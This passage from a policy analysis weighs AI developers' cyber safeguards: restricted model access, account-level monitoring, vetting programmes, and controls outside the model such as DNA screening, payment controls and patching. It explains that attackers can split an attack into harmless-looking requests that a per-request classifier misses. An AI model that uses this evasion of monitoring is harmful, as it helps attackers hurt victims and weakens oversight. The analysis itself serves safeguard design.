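Delaying attackers' access to an ability is most useful when few models have it. According to Pogorelec, a security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos 5.2 found were missed by all the other leading models it had tested. At least one other model had found each of the rest. Restricting Mythos alone would therefore keep the hardest flaws from attackers, but keeping the rest from them would require every developer with a capable model to restrict it too.

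A second difficulty is that states can train their own models. This objection largely holds for the most capable states, which a safeguard on a public model was never likely to stop for long. Less capable states may still depend on commercial models, and even the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in 2025 chose to use Claude, where the company could see its activity. A state that has to use a weaker model of its own loses some ability, but defenders can no longer see what it is doing.

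The individual steps of an attack can also look harmless. Many are ordinary administration, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a classifier that judges one request at a time can miss their combined purpose. Developers can respond by reviewing an account's activity over a longer period. Anthropic keeps traffic from its Mythos-class models for 30 days partly for this reason, and requires most members of its verification programme to let it retain data. Customers lose some privacy as a result, and human reviewers can check only a small part of the traffic. Safeguards at a late stage such as extortion avoid some of the problem because the purpose is easier to recognise by then, but they may act too late to protect the victim.

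#### The burden on defenders

Restrictions slow defenders down and sometimes keep them from the best tools. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the models the company offers to everyone "block most cyber work". All users can still review code, fix known problems and look for flaws in their own source code, but Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to check that an exploit works. Early data that Anthropic published at the launch of Fable 5 showed the safeguards triggering in fewer than 5 percent of sessions across all users, but they could affect a large share of a security analyst's work.

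Some defenders can pass vetting more easily than others. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, has two testers with suitable certificates, and can show evidence of recent client work. A new firm can't meet those conditions, even if it is honest. A volunteer who maintains free software can apply for Defense Access as an individual, but needs a paid account.

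AI companies also gain power over the security industry, because they now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Anthropic's first restricted release of Mythos went to around 50 major organisations, which initially had to keep their findings confidential. Critics thought this left smaller organisations exposed, and Anthropic then allowed participants to share their findings responsibly (Computing, *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*).

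Wider access programmes address part of this criticism, but a programme that quickly admits every small defender will also admit more impostors. This trade-off is easiest to accept at stages where a safeguard prevents serious harm and hardest at stages where attackers have plenty of other help.

#### A limit that moves

Both AI and safeguards can change which stage limits an attacker. In the worked example, once AI made it easy for the novice to move around inside the network, turning access into money became the main obstacle. A developer that had studied only the original attack would have placed its safeguards at the wrong stage for the new one. Attackers who can't get an exploit because of a safeguard may use stolen passwords instead, so a drop in requests for exploits doesn't prove that there are fewer attacks.

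The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to use incidents and new tests to keep updating their understanding of how attacks work. Covering every stage of an attack, as Anthropic does, helps protect against having picked the wrong one, but each extra stage adds legitimate users whom the classifier may block.

### Controls outside the model

Some controls lie outside any AI system. They do well on the fourth test because an attacker can't get around them by switching to an open model. Three examples affect very different stages.

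| Control | Stage it affects | Attackers it hinders most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Obtaining biological material | Novices and small groups | Works only if nearly all suppliers take part |
| Payment controls | Turning access into money | Criminals | Does little against spies and saboteurs |
| Faster patching | Getting in, and sometimes moving inside, through known flaws | All tiers, when they rely on those flaws | Owners are slow, and stolen passwords still work |

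Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening guards the step of obtaining a dangerous agent, which Bleek considers the greatest hurdle for terrorists. It may be more useful because safeguards on advice are uncertain. Most participants in one biology study reported no difficulty with them. The third test is also easier for a screening company than for an AI developer, because the company is examining a specific order from a named customer. But a state with its own laboratories may not need to order anything.

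Payment controls include reversing fraudulent transfers, checking the identity of people who exchange cryptocurrency, and recovering ransoms. The spam and bank-fraud studies found that criminals often had more trouble moving money than stealing it, so controls at this stage could be effective. Halving the share of each ransom that a group can spend reduces its income as much as halving its success rate would. However, the victim's computers are still locked, and the benefit comes only later, if lower profits lead fewer people to attempt the crime.

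Patching works earlier and against more kinds of attacker, and AI can speed up part of it. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced free, regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers and models to critical infrastructure defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces a $35 million fund of credits, partly for fixing live flaws in widely used software and automating that work. The company concedes that its partners have found many flaws but that this has not reduced the risk enough.

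Attackers can keep using a flaw until the owner of every vulnerable computer installs the fix. Hardly any owners had installed the PHP fixes a day after their release. Publishing a fix can even help attackers for a while, because they can study it to find the flaw, as the AI system that Google described in November did. How quickly owners install fixes matters more as AI finds flaws faster.
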